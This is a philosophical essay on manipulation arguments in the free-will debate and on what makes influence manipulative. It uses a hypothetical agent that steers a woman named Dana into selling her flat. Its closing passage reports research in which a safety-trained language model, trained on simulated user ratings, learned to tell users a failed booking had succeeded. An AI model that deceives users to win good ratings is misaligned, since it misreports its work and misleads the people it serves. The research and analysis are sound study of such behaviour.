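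A hard-liner can blame Plum for the murder and still say that the neuroscientists wronged him. De Marco and Cyr report the suggestion that we blame the manipulator and wrongly infer that his victim is innocent. Fischer has suggested that we notice Plum's loss of autonomy and mistake it for a loss of responsibility. The first suggestion can be tested with a case that has no manipulator. Natalie is a kind woman whose values change overnight because of a strange electromagnetic storm, and the next day she kills her neighbour. Anyone who excuses Natalie can't be doing so because they blame a manipulator.

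Responsibility may also come in degrees. Patrick Todd argues that an incompatibilist only needs to show that Ernie is less blameworthy than we would otherwise think. If Ernie is no different from anyone else in a deterministic world, then determinism makes everyone less blameworthy, which Todd takes to refute compatibilism. Some of his critics reply that a compatibilist can accept this, because everyone might deserve somewhat less blame than we suppose and still deserve some.

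### Looking for a difference inside the person

Demetriou takes a soft line on the 2001 version of Case 1, in which the neuroscientists directly produce Plum's every state, yet Pereboom also says that Plum regulates his own behaviour. Demetriou argues that if Plum controls what he does, the manipulation is harmless and we have no reason to excuse him. If the neuroscientists control it, Plum's states do not cause one another, just as one ball in a film seems to knock another away although the projector produces each image separately. In that case Plum isn't an agent, so compatibilists can excuse him without excusing ordinary people.

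Matheson answers that Plum and the neuroscientists could share control, since no mental state produces the next one on its own. A hungry man, for example, decides to eat cake partly because there is cake in the fridge. After their first intervention, the neuroscientists could watch Plum's brain and add something only when his own mental state would not be enough to produce the next one. Matheson compares them to a friend who badgers you to do something you have already agreed to do but might not do otherwise.

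This answer seems to keep Plum an agent. It also makes his situation less like ordinary determinism, because the manipulator watches for signs of wavering and adds whatever influence is needed, and nothing in the past or the laws of nature plays that role. A soft-liner could appeal to this difference. Some philosophers still hold that direct manipulation destroys agency, including Buckareff (2025) in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*.

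Fischer distinguishes Case 1 from Case 2. He is unsure that Plum escapes responsibility even in Case 1, but thinks that if Plum does, it is because the mechanism that produced the murder was not his own. The neuroscientists replaced his practical reasoning with a mechanism he had never taken responsibility for. In Case 2, they only gave him his starting dispositions. Everyone starts with dispositions they did not choose, and Plum has since made his way of reasoning his own.

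Pereboom replies that momentary outside influences affect our reasoning all the time. If someone behaves badly after hearing that the home team lost, we do not say that his reasoning belonged to somebody else. A compatibilist who said this about every such influence could hold very few people responsible for anything. That seems right, but the comparison also weakens Pereboom's argument. We usually do blame the disappointed fan, and the more closely pressing the button resembles giving someone bad news, the easier it is to blame Plum. Matheson thinks that rewriting Case 1 was unnecessary and made Pereboom's argument weaker.

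A related group of soft-line views holds that manipulation excuses people when it bypasses their capacities. In Mele's example, psychologists erase the values of a gentle woman called Sally while she sleeps and implant those of Chuck, a man who enjoys killing. Sally wakes with a desire to kill her neighbour George, finds that it fits her values, and kills him. At that moment, she and Chuck may be much alike in what they value and how they reason, but only Chuck acquired his values through his own efforts, having freely worked at becoming wholehearted about cruelty. This difference explains why many people blame only Chuck. The bypassing view also covers Natalie, because the storm bypassed her capacities too.

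The bypassing reply does not cover Ernie, who had no capacities for Diana to bypass. De Marco and Cyr use him to illustrate the general worry about soft-line replies that whenever a compatibilist adds a condition, an opponent can describe a manipulated person who meets it. A bypassing theorist might therefore excuse Sally and accept that Ernie is responsible. Treating the two cases differently is less tidy than giving one reply to both, but it isn't obviously a mistake, because only Sally lost a character she already had.

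### Does indeterminism help?

Cyr argues that manipulation cases are a problem even for libertarians about free will, who deny that determined choices are free. In his version, Diana lives in an indeterministic universe, so she can make her plan for Ernie likely to succeed but not certain. She gives him beliefs, desires and values that suit the plan, and she secretly arranges his life. For example, she makes him ill before a party where he would have met the love of his life, because meeting her would have made the planned act unthinkable. Diana would obliterate Ernie if he ever departed from the plan, but he never does.

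Cyr checks this Ernie against libertarian theories of three main types. They require undetermined events in the agent's mind, a special power of the agent to cause her own intentions, or decisions that need no cause at all. He concludes that Ernie can satisfy all of them, so anyone who still thinks Ernie is unfree has a reason to doubt libertarianism as well as compatibilism. Cyr himself does not think Ernie is unfree, but he argues that any problem manipulation arguments reveal is a problem for everyone who believes in free will. This would not threaten Pereboom's view, since he also rejects libertarian accounts and believes that nobody has the free will that basic desert requires.

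The two stories about Ernie differ, however, because Diana leaves the original Ernie alone after creating him but meddles with the second throughout his life. If the second Ernie seems unfree, the meddling may be the reason. De Marco and Cyr accept that it is hard to describe an agent who meets libertarian conditions but seems unfree only because of how someone designed him at the start. So far, libertarians share the problem mainly in cases where someone interferes during the agent's life.

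Dana is in that situation too. An example from Roger Clarke, which Cyr discusses, suggests that indeterminism would do little to protect her. Brown wants Smith to buy eggs from battery hens. Smith chooses freely in the libertarian sense, but whenever she picks the organic eggs, Brown erases her memory of choosing and she has to choose again. If her chance of picking the organic eggs is one half each time, the chance that she picks them ten times running is less than one in a thousand. Cyr denies that this is manipulation, because Brown doesn't influence Smith's values and she could make the better choice every time. But Brown will still almost certainly get what he wants.

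### Threats and arguments without deserved blame

Pereboom says that his argument is not "rationally coercive", meaning that a compatibilist who doesn't share his intuitions need not be irrational. But if his conclusion is right, Dana deserves neither credit nor blame for selling, whichever act the agent picks from the table. A human blackmailer wouldn't deserve blame for threatening her either, since he would have no more free will than she has. Someone might conclude that all six acts are equally innocent, or that they are equally bad because the sound argument produces her choice at least as reliably as the threat does.

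Neither conclusion follows. In his second step, Pereboom claims only that the four cases do not differ in ways that affect whether Plum deserves blame. They do differ in other ways. In Case 1, a group of people used Plum to get White killed, and in Case 4 nobody did. Similarly, if Dana never deserves blame, that is true of every row of her table and cannot distinguish the rows, but they still differ in other ways, such as whether a report is false or a blackmailer proposes to harm her.

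According to Caruso, Pereboom replaces deserved blame with a forward-looking kind meant to protect possible victims, repair relationships and improve the wrongdoer's character. The person blaming asks the wrongdoer why he did it and whether he thinks it was right, hoping he will recognise a bad disposition and try to change it. This works only with people who can respond to reasons, so reasons-responsiveness still matters, but as a condition for taking part in this exchange rather than as a basis for desert.

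People who act under threat can still be excused on this basis. Hilda opened the safe because she thought the robber's gun was loaded, and Grace opened it because she disliked her employers. On Pereboom's view, neither deserves blame. But only Grace has shown a disposition that her employers have reason to take up with her. In Hilda's case, the person who needs restraining is the robber. Pereboom compares detaining dangerous people with quarantining carriers of a disease, who may be equally undeserving of confinement. The comparison justifies the state in doing only the least harm that adequately protects others.

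Concern for people's rational capacities does not by itself distinguish threats from arguments. If Dana sells to keep her messages private, she is responding to a reason, perhaps sensibly. Pereboom can object that the threat harms her and fails to respect her rights. He counts respect for rights, including the right to liberty, as a good consequence, and he calls an act wrong when it ranks so low among the available options that someone suitably placed would be justified in protesting. Dana could protest that the agent could have sent her accurate price data instead. Whether the sale should bind her is a separate question, but a court could refuse to enforce it to discourage blackmail, without deciding what anyone deserves.

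Pereboom prefers some ways of expressing blame because they intimidate less. He recommends telling a wrongdoer that one is hurt, disappointed or sad instead of showing resentment. This moves blame away from threats and towards conversation, but some worries about influence remain, because Irving's guilt trips also relied on letting Tonya know how hurt he would be.

The sceptic has to give up the stronger sense of "ought". In *Free Will Skepticism and Obligation Skepticism*, Nelkin takes up the objection that even forward-looking blame requires that the person ought to have acted differently, and therefore could have. Pereboom concedes that if determinism leaves people no alternatives, one cannot fairly demand that they should have acted otherwise. He still uses "ought" in a weaker sense, to say that it would be better if people did not act this way and to recommend that they refrain in future.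 "You ought not to threaten Dana" is then a recommendation, but it may still change what a would-be blackmailer does.

The appeal to consequences also makes the prohibition less secure. Nelkin objects that this kind of view could favour violating one person's rights to prevent more violations elsewhere. Pereboom considers magistrates who could secretly frame an innocent man to stop a deadly riot. He replies that such schemes almost always come to light and destroy confidence in the courts, so the expected harm is high. An agent with good forecasts could weaken this reply if it correctly predicted that a particular threat would stay secret and do more good than harm. The sceptic would then need another reason to forbid the threat.

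## How does steering a person differ from merely causing what they do?

Someone might defend Dana's agent by saying that other forces already control her. Her parents, her bank and the newspapers have all shaped what she wants, so the agent only adds one more influence, perhaps a kinder one. Rogers and Skinner (1956) debated a general version of this view in *Some Issues Concerning the Control of Human Behavior*. B. F. Skinner, a behaviourist psychologist, held that the environment controls everyone's behaviour, so people who refuse to exercise control merely leave it to somebody else. He had already written in *Science and Human Behavior, Chapter 15* (B. F. Skinner Foundation) that nobody could avoid the problem any longer by denying that control was possible. When critics asked who would do the controlling, he answered in *Cumulative Record. Chapter 32* (B. F. Skinner Foundation) that they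 should ask which cultural conditions make people act like tyrants and which make them act with good will.

The psychotherapist Carl Rogers granted in 1956 that a therapist sets up conditions, in which the client has little say, and predicts their effects. He thought therapy was different because of the effect he aimed at, a client who directs herself. Skinner later gave him too little credit for that concession when he complained, in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Recent Issues. Chapter 7*, that therapists like Rogers insist they exercise no control at all.

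Daniel Dennett argues that something can cause our behaviour without controlling it. In *Elbow Room* (1984), he says that a controller must be able to drive a thing into whichever of its normal states the controller wants. A controller therefore needs wants, as well as feedback so that it can correct mistakes. NASA cannot control a spacecraft that has drifted out of reach, although sunlight reflected from the Earth still affects the craft. Dana's distant past is a cause of what she does, but it has no wants and cannot respond if she does something else. Skinner is right that some people arrange conditions to get the behaviour they want from others, but it doesn't follow that everyone is controlled all the time.

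A robber makes a bank manager act against her will. The philosopher Robert Kane describes another kind of control, "covert nonconstraining control", in which the controller arranges for people to have the desires it wants them to have, so they never feel thwarted and would not notice the control. Kane's example is the community in Skinner's novel *Walden Two*, whose members can do whatever they like because their upbringing has taught them to like only what they can have. According to *Agency, Teleological Control and Robust Causation* (Usher, 2018), Kane thinks compatibilists struggle to say how such people differ from the rest of us if the laws of nature determine our values too.

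### Causes that survive a change of circumstances

Deery and Nahmias answered in 2017 using interventionism, a theory of causation developed mainly by the philosopher James Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. On this theory, *X* causes *Y* if, in at least some circumstances, setting *X* to a different value, while leaving its usual causes and everything else alone, would change *Y*. A falling barometer predicts a storm but doesn't cause it, because pushing the needle down by hand brings no rain. Changing Dana's decision from "sell" to "keep" would stop the sale, so her decision is a cause of it. If swapping the agent's letter for a blank sheet would change her decision, the letter is a cause of her decision. The theory explains causation in terms of causation, since setting a variable is itself causing something. Woodward (2023) accepts this circularity in *Supplement to Causation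 and Manipulability*.

Tierney and Glick, in *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood*, name two ways a cause can be stronger or weaker: reliability and stability. Reliability is how many different settings of the cause predict the effect while circumstances stay the same. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, give the example of a world-class darts player, whose decision to aim at a given number is a good guide to where the dart will land. Stability is how much circumstances can change before the cause no longer produces the effect. A shot in the heart kills in almost any circumstances, but a shot in the leg kills only if help is far away.

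Deery and Nahmias call something the "causal source" of an act if, of all the act's causes, it has the strongest connection to the act. They hold that a person is fully free and responsible only if the source lies in her own psychology. They apply this to a version of Mele's zygote case in which Diana designs a man so that he will steal a wallet. Torek retells their test in *How Manipulation Arguments Mischaracterize Determinism*. Suppose the man's sister phones with exciting news just as he finds the wallet. An ordinary thief would take the call and forget about the money. Diana, however, would have foreseen the call and arranged for her man to switch off his phone earlier in the day. He can't arrange this himself, because he doesn't know that his sister will ring. Diana's decision therefore predicts the theft across more circumstances than his own decision does, so she is its causal source.

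In a deterministic world, an ordinary thief's actions have causes, but nothing steers him toward theft. The state of the universe thirty years earlier led him to steal a wallet, but a few small changes to that state would have led to something else, and nothing would have intervened to make him steal it anyway. A compatibilist can use this difference to distinguish Kane's controlled citizens from people whose values merely have causes.

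### Dana and ten disturbances

Suppose that exactly one of ten equally likely things will happen to Dana in the week before she decides about her flat.

| What happens | What Dana does if left alone | What the agent does about it |
|---|---|---|
| Her roof starts to leak | Sells | Nothing |
| She gets a job in another city | Sells | Nothing |
| Her sister phones and urges her to stay | Keeps | Shows her what her sister made by selling |
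| A newspaper predicts rising prices | Keeps | Sends her a gloomier forecast |
| A friend moves in next door | Keeps | Finds her a flat near two other friends |
| She falls ill and dreads packing | Keeps | Offers to pay for packers |
| Her mortgage payments fall | Keeps | Raises its offer |
| The council plans a park nearby | Keeps | Dwells on the years of building work |
| She reads about sellers who regretted it | Keeps | Sends her a happy seller's story |
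| An old photograph makes her sentimental | Keeps | Waits a day and asks again |

Dana sells in two cases out of ten if left alone, matching the 20% in the agent's response model. She sells in all ten if each of the agent's answers works. A letter of selected data with no follow-up might get her to sell in seven. That letter would be a powerful cause, but its success would depend on what else happened that week. The agent is steering her because it adapts its actions to the week's events to keep the outcome the same.

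Let *p*(*a*, *s*) be the probability that Dana sells if the agent does *a* and disturbance *s* occurs. An agent that must choose beforehand can do no better than the act with the highest average *p*(*a*, *s*) over the ten disturbances. An agent that watches first has the advantage because it can pick the best act for each *s*. Its average is never lower, and it is higher whenever no single act is best for every disturbance.

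Watching the target can also replace much of the forecasting. Usher simulated a predator chasing prey that changed direction at random. The predator had no model of where the prey would go next. At each step it moved towards the prey's current position, at a higher speed than the prey, and in all twenty runs he plots, the distance between them shrank to zero. He borrows William James's comparison of iron filings with Romeo. Iron filings move straight towards a magnet, but if someone puts a card in the way, they press against it. Romeo, finding a wall between himself and Juliet, changes his path to reach the same goal, by climbing the wall or going round it.

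The agent could also succeed with a rather poor model of Dana. If each approach has only a 40% chance of working, and the agent can see whether it worked and try again, the chance that at least one of five approaches succeeds is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. This assumes that earlier failures don't make later approaches less likely to work, but in practice Dana might get annoyed and block the agent's messages. The agent doesn't need to foresee the sister's call either, if it can respond to it the next morning. Deery and Nahmias have since argued that the manipulation argument succeeds only if a manipulator in a deterministic world is a perfect predictor. De Marco and Cyr reply that people who predict imperfectly still form effective long-term plans and control one another.

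Usher disagrees with Deery and Nahmias about Diana because he gives so much weight to feedback. She based her plan on the actual state of the world and then left it to run. If something made it rain on the day of the theft, she could do nothing about it, so Usher counts the man she manipulated as responsible. Tierney and Glick reply that to test Diana's plan, we should instead imagine a world in which it was always going to rain, where she would have planned for rain. Both ways of changing the circumstances seem legitimate. They give different results only for a manipulator who foresees everything and then stops watching, and Dana's agent is not like that.

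### Tracing an act back to its source

On Usher's own theory, a person is responsible for an effect if she is its "earliest source of robust causation". An effect is robust to the extent that it would still have happened in slightly different situations. Someone who shoots a man in the heart is therefore more responsible for his death than someone who lets him flee through a jungle where one traveller in ten dies. To find the earliest source, we trace the act back for as long as the causation remains robust. For an ordinary selfish person, we stop at his intentions and character, because the countless influences that formed them could easily have produced someone else. For the victim of an indoctrinator, we continue back to the indoctrinator, who would have corrected any deviation. Her degree of responsibility depends on the difference between her control over the outcome and the indoctrinator's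 control over her.

In *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, Buckareff focuses on how an intention leads to an act. An intention or desire can cause the movement it is about without the person acting intentionally. In Donald Davidson's example, a climber wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope, and the thought unnerves him so much that he loosens his grip. Christopher Peacocke imagined a neurophysiologist who reads a person's intentions and decides to produce the nerve impulses needed to carry them out. The person's arm goes where he meant it to go, but only because someone else chose to move it. Buckareff argues that Pereboom's first case has the same structure, because the neuroscientists' intention lies on the causal path to Plum's decision, and that Plum therefore does not intentionally decide to kill White.

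This may be right about Plum, but it explains little about Dana's case. Her agent sends letters and doesn't manipulate her neurons. The letters affect what she believes and wants, and she then deliberates, decides and signs the contract herself. If that were a deviant route, no one who acted on an advertisement would act intentionally. Usher's account and that of Deery and Nahmias apply to her more easily, because they depend on how firmly a controller secures the outcome and don't require the controller to operate on her brain.

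### Can two people be the source of one act?

Tierney and Glick object that the two measures of causal strength can rank different people first. Suppose a mafia boss hires an assassin, who decides to poison the victim's dinner on a Thursday. The boss's order is the more stable cause, because it would still stand if the assassin caught a cold, and he could hire someone else if she failed. But her decision is the more reliable cause, because it determines how and when the victim dies, while the boss decides little more than whether to hire her. If a source must rank first on both measures, neither decision is a source, and neither the boss nor the assassin is responsible.

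Each way of repairing the account creates a problem. If coming first on one measure is enough, boss and assassin are both responsible, but so is the man Diana designed, since his decision is as reliable a cause of the theft as hers. If only stability counts, a pothole could be the source of a car crash and excuse a driver who wasn't looking at the road. If being a source comes in degrees, Diana's man is as much the source of his theft as any ordinary thief is of his, so the account no longer distinguishes them as it was meant to.

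The same difficulty arises with Dana, who chooses when to sign and whether to include the curtains, while the agent makes sure that she signs. The agent's responsibility need not reduce hers. Torek points out that when several people work towards a goal, responsibility typically multiplies, so a second culprit does not halve the guilt of the first. The agent can be fully responsible for getting Dana to sell, but that does not settle how far her choice was her own.

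The account helps identify where to intervene, which Tierney and Glick think it does better than identifying whom to blame. If Dana's sister wants to protect her from a single misleading letter, she can throw the letter away. If an agent is steering Dana, throwing away one letter achieves very little, because the agent will send another. Her sister would have to stop the agent or cut off the information it uses to adjust.

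### Views that put the manipulator first

De Marco and Cyr survey other accounts on which a manipulated person is less responsible because of what the manipulator does or intends. Gideon Yaffe's account is the closest to the idea of steering. He compares a prisoner whose captor raises him in a dark room to make him docile with someone who suffers the same upbringing through bad luck. If the prisoner began to develop an independent mind, his captor would intervene to make him docile again, so he has fewer possible lives than the unlucky man, who would have turned out differently.

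De Marco and Cyr raise two difficulties for this. A manipulator might rewrite someone's values and then die, and his death wouldn't seem to make the victim any freer. Conversely, a manipulator might stand ready to intervene and never need to. In Harry Frankfurt's famous example, a neuroscientist will make a man choose a certain way if he doesn't do so on his own, but the man does. Fewer lives are open to him too, yet he seems responsible for his choice. Dana is in his position in the week when her roof leaks, because she sells for her own reasons and the agent does nothing. The agent's readiness to correct her doesn't make that sale any less hers. If steering makes a difference to her choice, it does so in the other eight weeks, through what the agent actually sends.

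Robyn Repko Waller therefore requires an actual intervention. On her view, a person deserves less praise or blame for an act if someone else effectively intended it and intervened to bring it about, unless the person deliberately got them to intend it. But this principle also applies to a man who has sworn off snacks and eats a chocolate bar because a friend suggests it. Waller can answer that he is only slightly less blameworthy. De Marco and Cyr object that her principle gives no reason to reduce blame any further for the man Diana designed. Marcela Herdova asks instead how far one person has become another's tool. The typical signs she lists include covertness, a lack of consent, the controller's stake in the result and the absence of any influence in return, and Dana's agent shows most of them.

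Views based on the manipulator's aim have trouble with cases where the wrong person is manipulated by mistake. Suppose the psychologists who gave gentle Sally a killer's values had gone to the wrong address, and had meant to alter another woman who would kill someone else. Nobody intended Sally to kill her neighbour, but she seems just as innocent as if they had. Views based on control face a similar problem when the manipulator succeeds by luck. Suppose a trainee neurosurgeon turns a kind woman into a murderer at his first attempt and then fails with every later patient. His success was so fragile that her own decision is the more stable cause of the killing, so she would count as its source on Deery and Nahmias's account. But few people who excuse an expert's victim would blame this woman because her surgeon was a beginner.

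Bypassing views can explain these verdicts, since in each case a drastic change in someone's values bypassed her capacity to assess them. In these extreme cases, what happened to the victim seems to matter more than the skill or purpose of whoever did it. It is less clear whether this is also true of everyday influence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few philosophers have explored whether tactics like Irving's take away freedom on a small scale.

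Deery and Nahmias also appeal to experiments in which people judged manipulated agents. Phillips and Shaw (2015) found that people blamed such agents less when they did what the manipulator intended than when their act was an accidental result of the manipulation. De Marco and Cyr note that the difference was small. They also question a comparison by Murray and Lombrozo (2017) between two stories about a businessman. In one, somebody drugs him so that he desperately wants to kill, and he does. In the other, a nut falls into his coffee and he flips the table, killing the person opposite, because he would rather kill someone than be scalded. People may excuse the drugged man because somebody intended the killing, or because the drug, unlike the nut, changed what he wanted. A cleaner test would give him the same drug in both stories, once on purpose and once through a pharmacist's mistake.

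### The devoted teacher

Steering someone doesn't always make their choices less free. A good teacher also steers. If a pupil doesn't follow her first explanation of fractions, she draws a cake, then tries coins, then talks to his parents, and she continues until he can add a half and a third. Her determination may be a more stable cause of his answering "five sixths" than anything in his own psychology, yet nobody thinks this makes the answer less his own.

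Usher replies that good education leaves people with varied values and ways of thinking, while indoctrination makes them uniform. This is plausible for politics and religion, but every pupil in a successful arithmetic class gives the same answer. His theory also has trouble with good arguments. He says a friend's advice to kill White would not reduce Plum's responsibility, because advice has no robust effect on what Plum intends. But the sound argument fitted to Dana has a very robust effect, at 99%, so on his theory it ought to reduce her responsibility at least as much as the false report does at 80%.

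We can better distinguish the teacher by what would make her stop. She would stop teaching an answer if she discovered it was wrong, and the skill she gives her pupil helps him catch her mistakes. Rogers similarly said that therapy aimed at a client who directs herself. Dana's agent would carry on even if selling were a disaster for her, and its success doesn't make her any better at judging the next offer. The sound argument does give her a reason she can check, but the agent would have sent the false report if that had worked better.

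## What makes an influence manipulative?

Philosophers define manipulation in different ways, so they disagree about whether someone can be manipulated with good reasons, as when Dana's agent sends her a sound argument only because it works. In a 2025 book that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, Shlomo Cohen argues that no strict definition is possible. He thinks that when we call an influence manipulative, we see it through a metaphor he calls "mechanification", the idea of operating a person like a machine. The metaphor fits some influences better than others. But Dana's agent operates her like a machine whatever it sends, so if fitting the metaphor were enough to make an influence manipulative, even sending her the full price data would be manipulation. A useful definition has to distinguish the agent's manipulative messages from its other messages, even though all of them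 are inputs to a mechanism.

### Bypassing reason and hiding the influence

One common idea is that manipulation bypasses a person's reason. This best fits the popular image of subliminal advertising, in which a message to drink Coke flashes past too quickly to notice and viewers go to the fridge. Real subliminal advertising is probably much less effective, and few real tactics bypass reason in this way. Irving's guilt trips depend on Tonya thinking about what he says. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, describes a sceptical politician who quotes Scripture to attract religious voters. His plan depends on their reasoning, because he needs them to infer that he is like them.

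A weaker version holds that manipulation adds non-rational influences to a person's deliberation. This is too broad, because it would include wearing a smart suit to a job interview, which few people would call manipulative. The applicant hopes the suit will make an impression, although it is poor evidence of what he is like on other days.

If every influence is described as a mechanism, "bypassing reason" no longer seems to distinguish manipulation from argument, because an argument and a subliminal flash both work by changing Dana's brain. A defender of the phrase can reply that deliberation is one of the mechanisms in her brain, and the flash doesn't go through it. This reply handles the subliminal case but not the messages in Dana's table, because she reads and thinks about every one.

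Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum instead define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition covers the surgeon who chooses between survival and fatality figures, because patients rarely notice that the wording has affected them. It excludes a teenager who nags his parents for a new phone, because they know what he is doing and why.

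Hidden influence is also too common to define manipulation if we look at mechanisms, because nobody can observe most of what happens in her own brain when an argument convinces her. Alan Strudler's version avoids this problem by counting an influence as manipulative if it works only because the person is unaware of how it works. If the agent told Dana that it had picked its figures because they favoured selling, and had waited until she was tired, the figures would probably lose most of their effect. If it admitted that it had chosen the sound argument because she would find it convincing, she could still check the argument and accept it. Disclosure therefore distinguishes the two messages, whatever happens in her brain, though this test fails to count the nagging teenager as manipulative.

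### Trickery and pressure

Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them. A belief falls short if it is false, and guilt falls short if the person has done nothing wrong. The standard example is Shakespeare's Iago, who uses a planted handkerchief to convince Othello that his faithful wife has betrayed him. This account can still distinguish manipulation from other influences when we describe people as mechanisms, because whether a shopper has a false belief about prices, for example, depends on the market as well as on her brain.

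The account has more trouble with pressure. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk describes Mark, a terrible cook, who tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself if she doesn't eat his food. Carola may be right to believe him and to be worried. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described milder cases in 1986. In one, a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient doesn't take a drug. She isn't convinced she should, but she takes it to stay on good terms with him. They place manipulation between persuasion and coercion, where refusing is awkward but not overwhelmingly difficult.

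If all manipulation is supposed to involve pressure, Iago is a counterexample, since he tricks Othello without needing to pressure him. But most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one kind of manipulation. It also matters how pressure is measured. If it is measured by how much worse the influencer makes refusing, the doctor applies some and the sound argument involves none. If it is measured by the probability that the person gives in, the sound argument involves more pressure than the blackmail, which can't be right.

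In 1978 Joel Rudinow combined the two ideas, defining manipulation as either deception or playing on someone's supposed weakness. This covers more of the examples but doesn't explain what the examples have in common. Noggle now suggests that trickery and pressure both involve mistakes. Trickery gives someone a faulty belief or emotion, and pressure gets her to act against her own better judgement. But if Carola sensibly decides that a bad lunch is better than an injured husband, it is hard to see what mistake she has made.

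### Changing the facts about the market

Other accounts focus on how people respond to reasons. Gorin suggested in 2018 that manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Massimo Renzo argued in 2025 that manipulators intentionally interfere with a person's efforts to respond to her reasons, and use her own powers of reasoning to do it.

Gorin's earlier paper contains a good example for these accounts. Ms Jackson is ninety, seriously ill, and wants every treatment she can get. Her doctor has already decided not to give her a scarce one. To avoid upsetting her, he quotes the fatality rate instead of the survival rate, and she turns the treatment down. Her decision depends on his wording rather than on what she cares about.

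These accounts don't need a contrast between reasons and mechanisms. A working thermometer and one stuck at 20 degrees are both mechanisms, but only the working one would give a different reading if the room got colder. We can test Dana's messages the same way, by asking which of them would change if the facts were different.

Suppose that ten equally important figures, such as recent sale prices and mortgage rates, bear on whether she should sell. Eight of them favour selling in a good market for sellers, but only three do in a bad one. The full price data, which gets her to sell 35% of the time, contains all ten figures, so she would see how many favour selling. The selected data, which gets her to sell 70% of the time, contains only three. The agent can find three that favour selling in either market, so the message would favour selling in both, though the particular numbers might differ.

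This matters if Dana takes the three figures for a random sample. Three figures drawn at random would all favour selling about 47% of the time in the good market (8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8) and about 0.8% of the time in the bad one (3/10 × 2/9 × 1/8). She would therefore think the message 56 times as likely in the good market. If she at first thought the two markets equally likely, she would now be 98% sure that she was in the good one. But the agent would have found three such figures in either market, so the message gives her no evidence about which one she is in, even though every figure is true.

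A message can track the market more or less closely. If only two figures favoured selling, the agent would have to send a weaker message or start lying. The false report doesn't depend on the market at all. The agent's timing is a separate fault, because Dana's tiredness has nothing to do with whether she should sell.

### Good reasons as levers

The sound argument would also stop being sound if its premises became false, but the agent would then look for something else that worked. Gorin thinks people can manipulate others using only good reasons. Suppose a man plans to tell his friend an outrageous lie in two months. To win her trust, he spends the two months giving her sensible advice and sound arguments, but he has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. She had good reason to believe everything he said, but if she later read his diary, she could reasonably conclude that he had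 been manipulating her. Claudia Mills wrote that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers", and Gorin adds that a good reason is sometimes the most effective lever.

Klenk defines manipulation by this indifference. A manipulator may use a method that reveals reasons to the other person, but that isn't why he chooses it. Klenk compares this to what Harry Frankfurt calls bullshitting, which is speaking without caring whether what one says is true. The definition covers Mark, who will use whatever gets his food eaten. It also covers a politician who argues well for protecting the environment but cares only about votes, and a cafeteria manager who arranges the food so that pupils pick the healthy dishes.

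Klenk tests for indifference by asking whether the influencer would have chosen a different method if this one hadn't revealed reasons. An influencer who would have done so passes, but some manipulators pass this test too. Suppose only good reasons could influence Dana. A method that revealed none would fail, so even an agent that cared only about the sale would have chosen a different one. Klenk recognizes this problem in the case of Mr Spock, who can be influenced only with written proofs. He adds a second condition, that the method must in fact reveal reasons, but a proof sent to Spock also meets that condition.

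It would be better to hold the effect constant by supposing that a meaningless string of letters would make Dana sell just as reliably as the sound argument. An honest adviser would still send the argument, but Dana's agent would have no preference between the two. On this version of Klenk's account, the agent manipulates Dana even when it sends the full price data.

That seems right about the agent but odd about Dana. If she sells after studying complete and accurate data, her decision is as well founded as if an honest adviser had sent the data. Perhaps the agent can act manipulatively without making her choice defective. Its indifference gives her good reason not to trust its next message, but whether this sale was voluntary seems to depend more on the message she actually received.

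### Whose reasons count?

Anyone who defines manipulation by whether an influence tracks reasons must say which reasons count. Gorin describes Jacques, who believes that life without God would be meaningless and not worth living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, shows him the most powerful arguments against God's existence, and Jacques kills himself. Jacques responded to a reason if the standard is his own beliefs and values, but James exploited a terrible mistake if the standard is the reasons Jacques really had. Most people would probably say that James manipulated him, which favours the second, objective standard.

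Ms Jackson's case supports using the person's own standard. An impartial observer might agree that a younger patient should have the scarce treatment, so her refusal may have been the right result. But her doctor still seems to have manipulated her, because he turned her against her own aims. Renzo can explain this without giving up objective reasons, because he also counts getting someone to do the right thing for the wrong reason as manipulation.

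Dana's ten figures are all about money. Suppose she grew up in the flat and would rather keep it, even at a loss. The full price data would track the market perfectly but might still draw her attention away from what she cares about most. If her sister sends her an old photograph of the family in the kitchen, it could be an emotional trick or a reminder of a reason to keep the flat. An agent that could choose the standard for judging its own messages would choose money when prices favoured a sale and peace of mind when they didn't.

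One compromise is to use the person's own values together with the true facts, which in Dana's case means her values and the actual facts about the market. This works well for Dana and Ms Jackson, but it doesn't obviously work for Jacques, whose mistake may have been about what makes life worth living.

A threat can meet whichever standard one picks. If the agent really will publish Dana's messages, she has a real reason to sell, and she would lose that reason if the agent withdrew the threat. Testing whether an influence tracks reasons can help distinguish manipulation from persuasion, but coercion needs a separate account.

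### Manipulation that nobody intended

Noggle defines manipulation as a kind of "attempt", Gorin as influence that "deliberately" fails to track reasons, and Renzo as intentional interference. All three definitions seem to require someone who means to manipulate. Kate Manne's example of Joan suggests that this requirement is too strict even for people. Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her, and they feel guilty, though she never consciously intends them to.

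The requirement of intent is even harder to apply to software. Sunstein, in *Manipulation* (2025), gives the example of a social media platform whose AI learns which videos each user is likely to click on, in order to keep people engaged. Some teenagers seem to become addicted, though perhaps nobody at the company wanted that. Jongepier and Klenk, in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), report an argument by three of their contributors that such manipulation emerges from the system and can't be traced to any individual's intentions.

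One could refuse to call a system that selects only for clicks manipulative, or blame its designers for not taking enough care. Klenk's account applies more directly, because the system selects its methods regardless of whether they reveal reasons. One can also drop "deliberately" from Gorin's definition and ask only whether the system's messages would change if the facts did.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed how a language model can learn to manipulate without anyone telling it to. They used a version of Meta's Llama 3 that already had safety training. Other language models played its users and rated its replies, and the researchers repeatedly trained it towards replies with good ratings. In one setting, the model tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed. The simulated users couldn't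 see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted it, so the model learned to tell them the booking had gone through.

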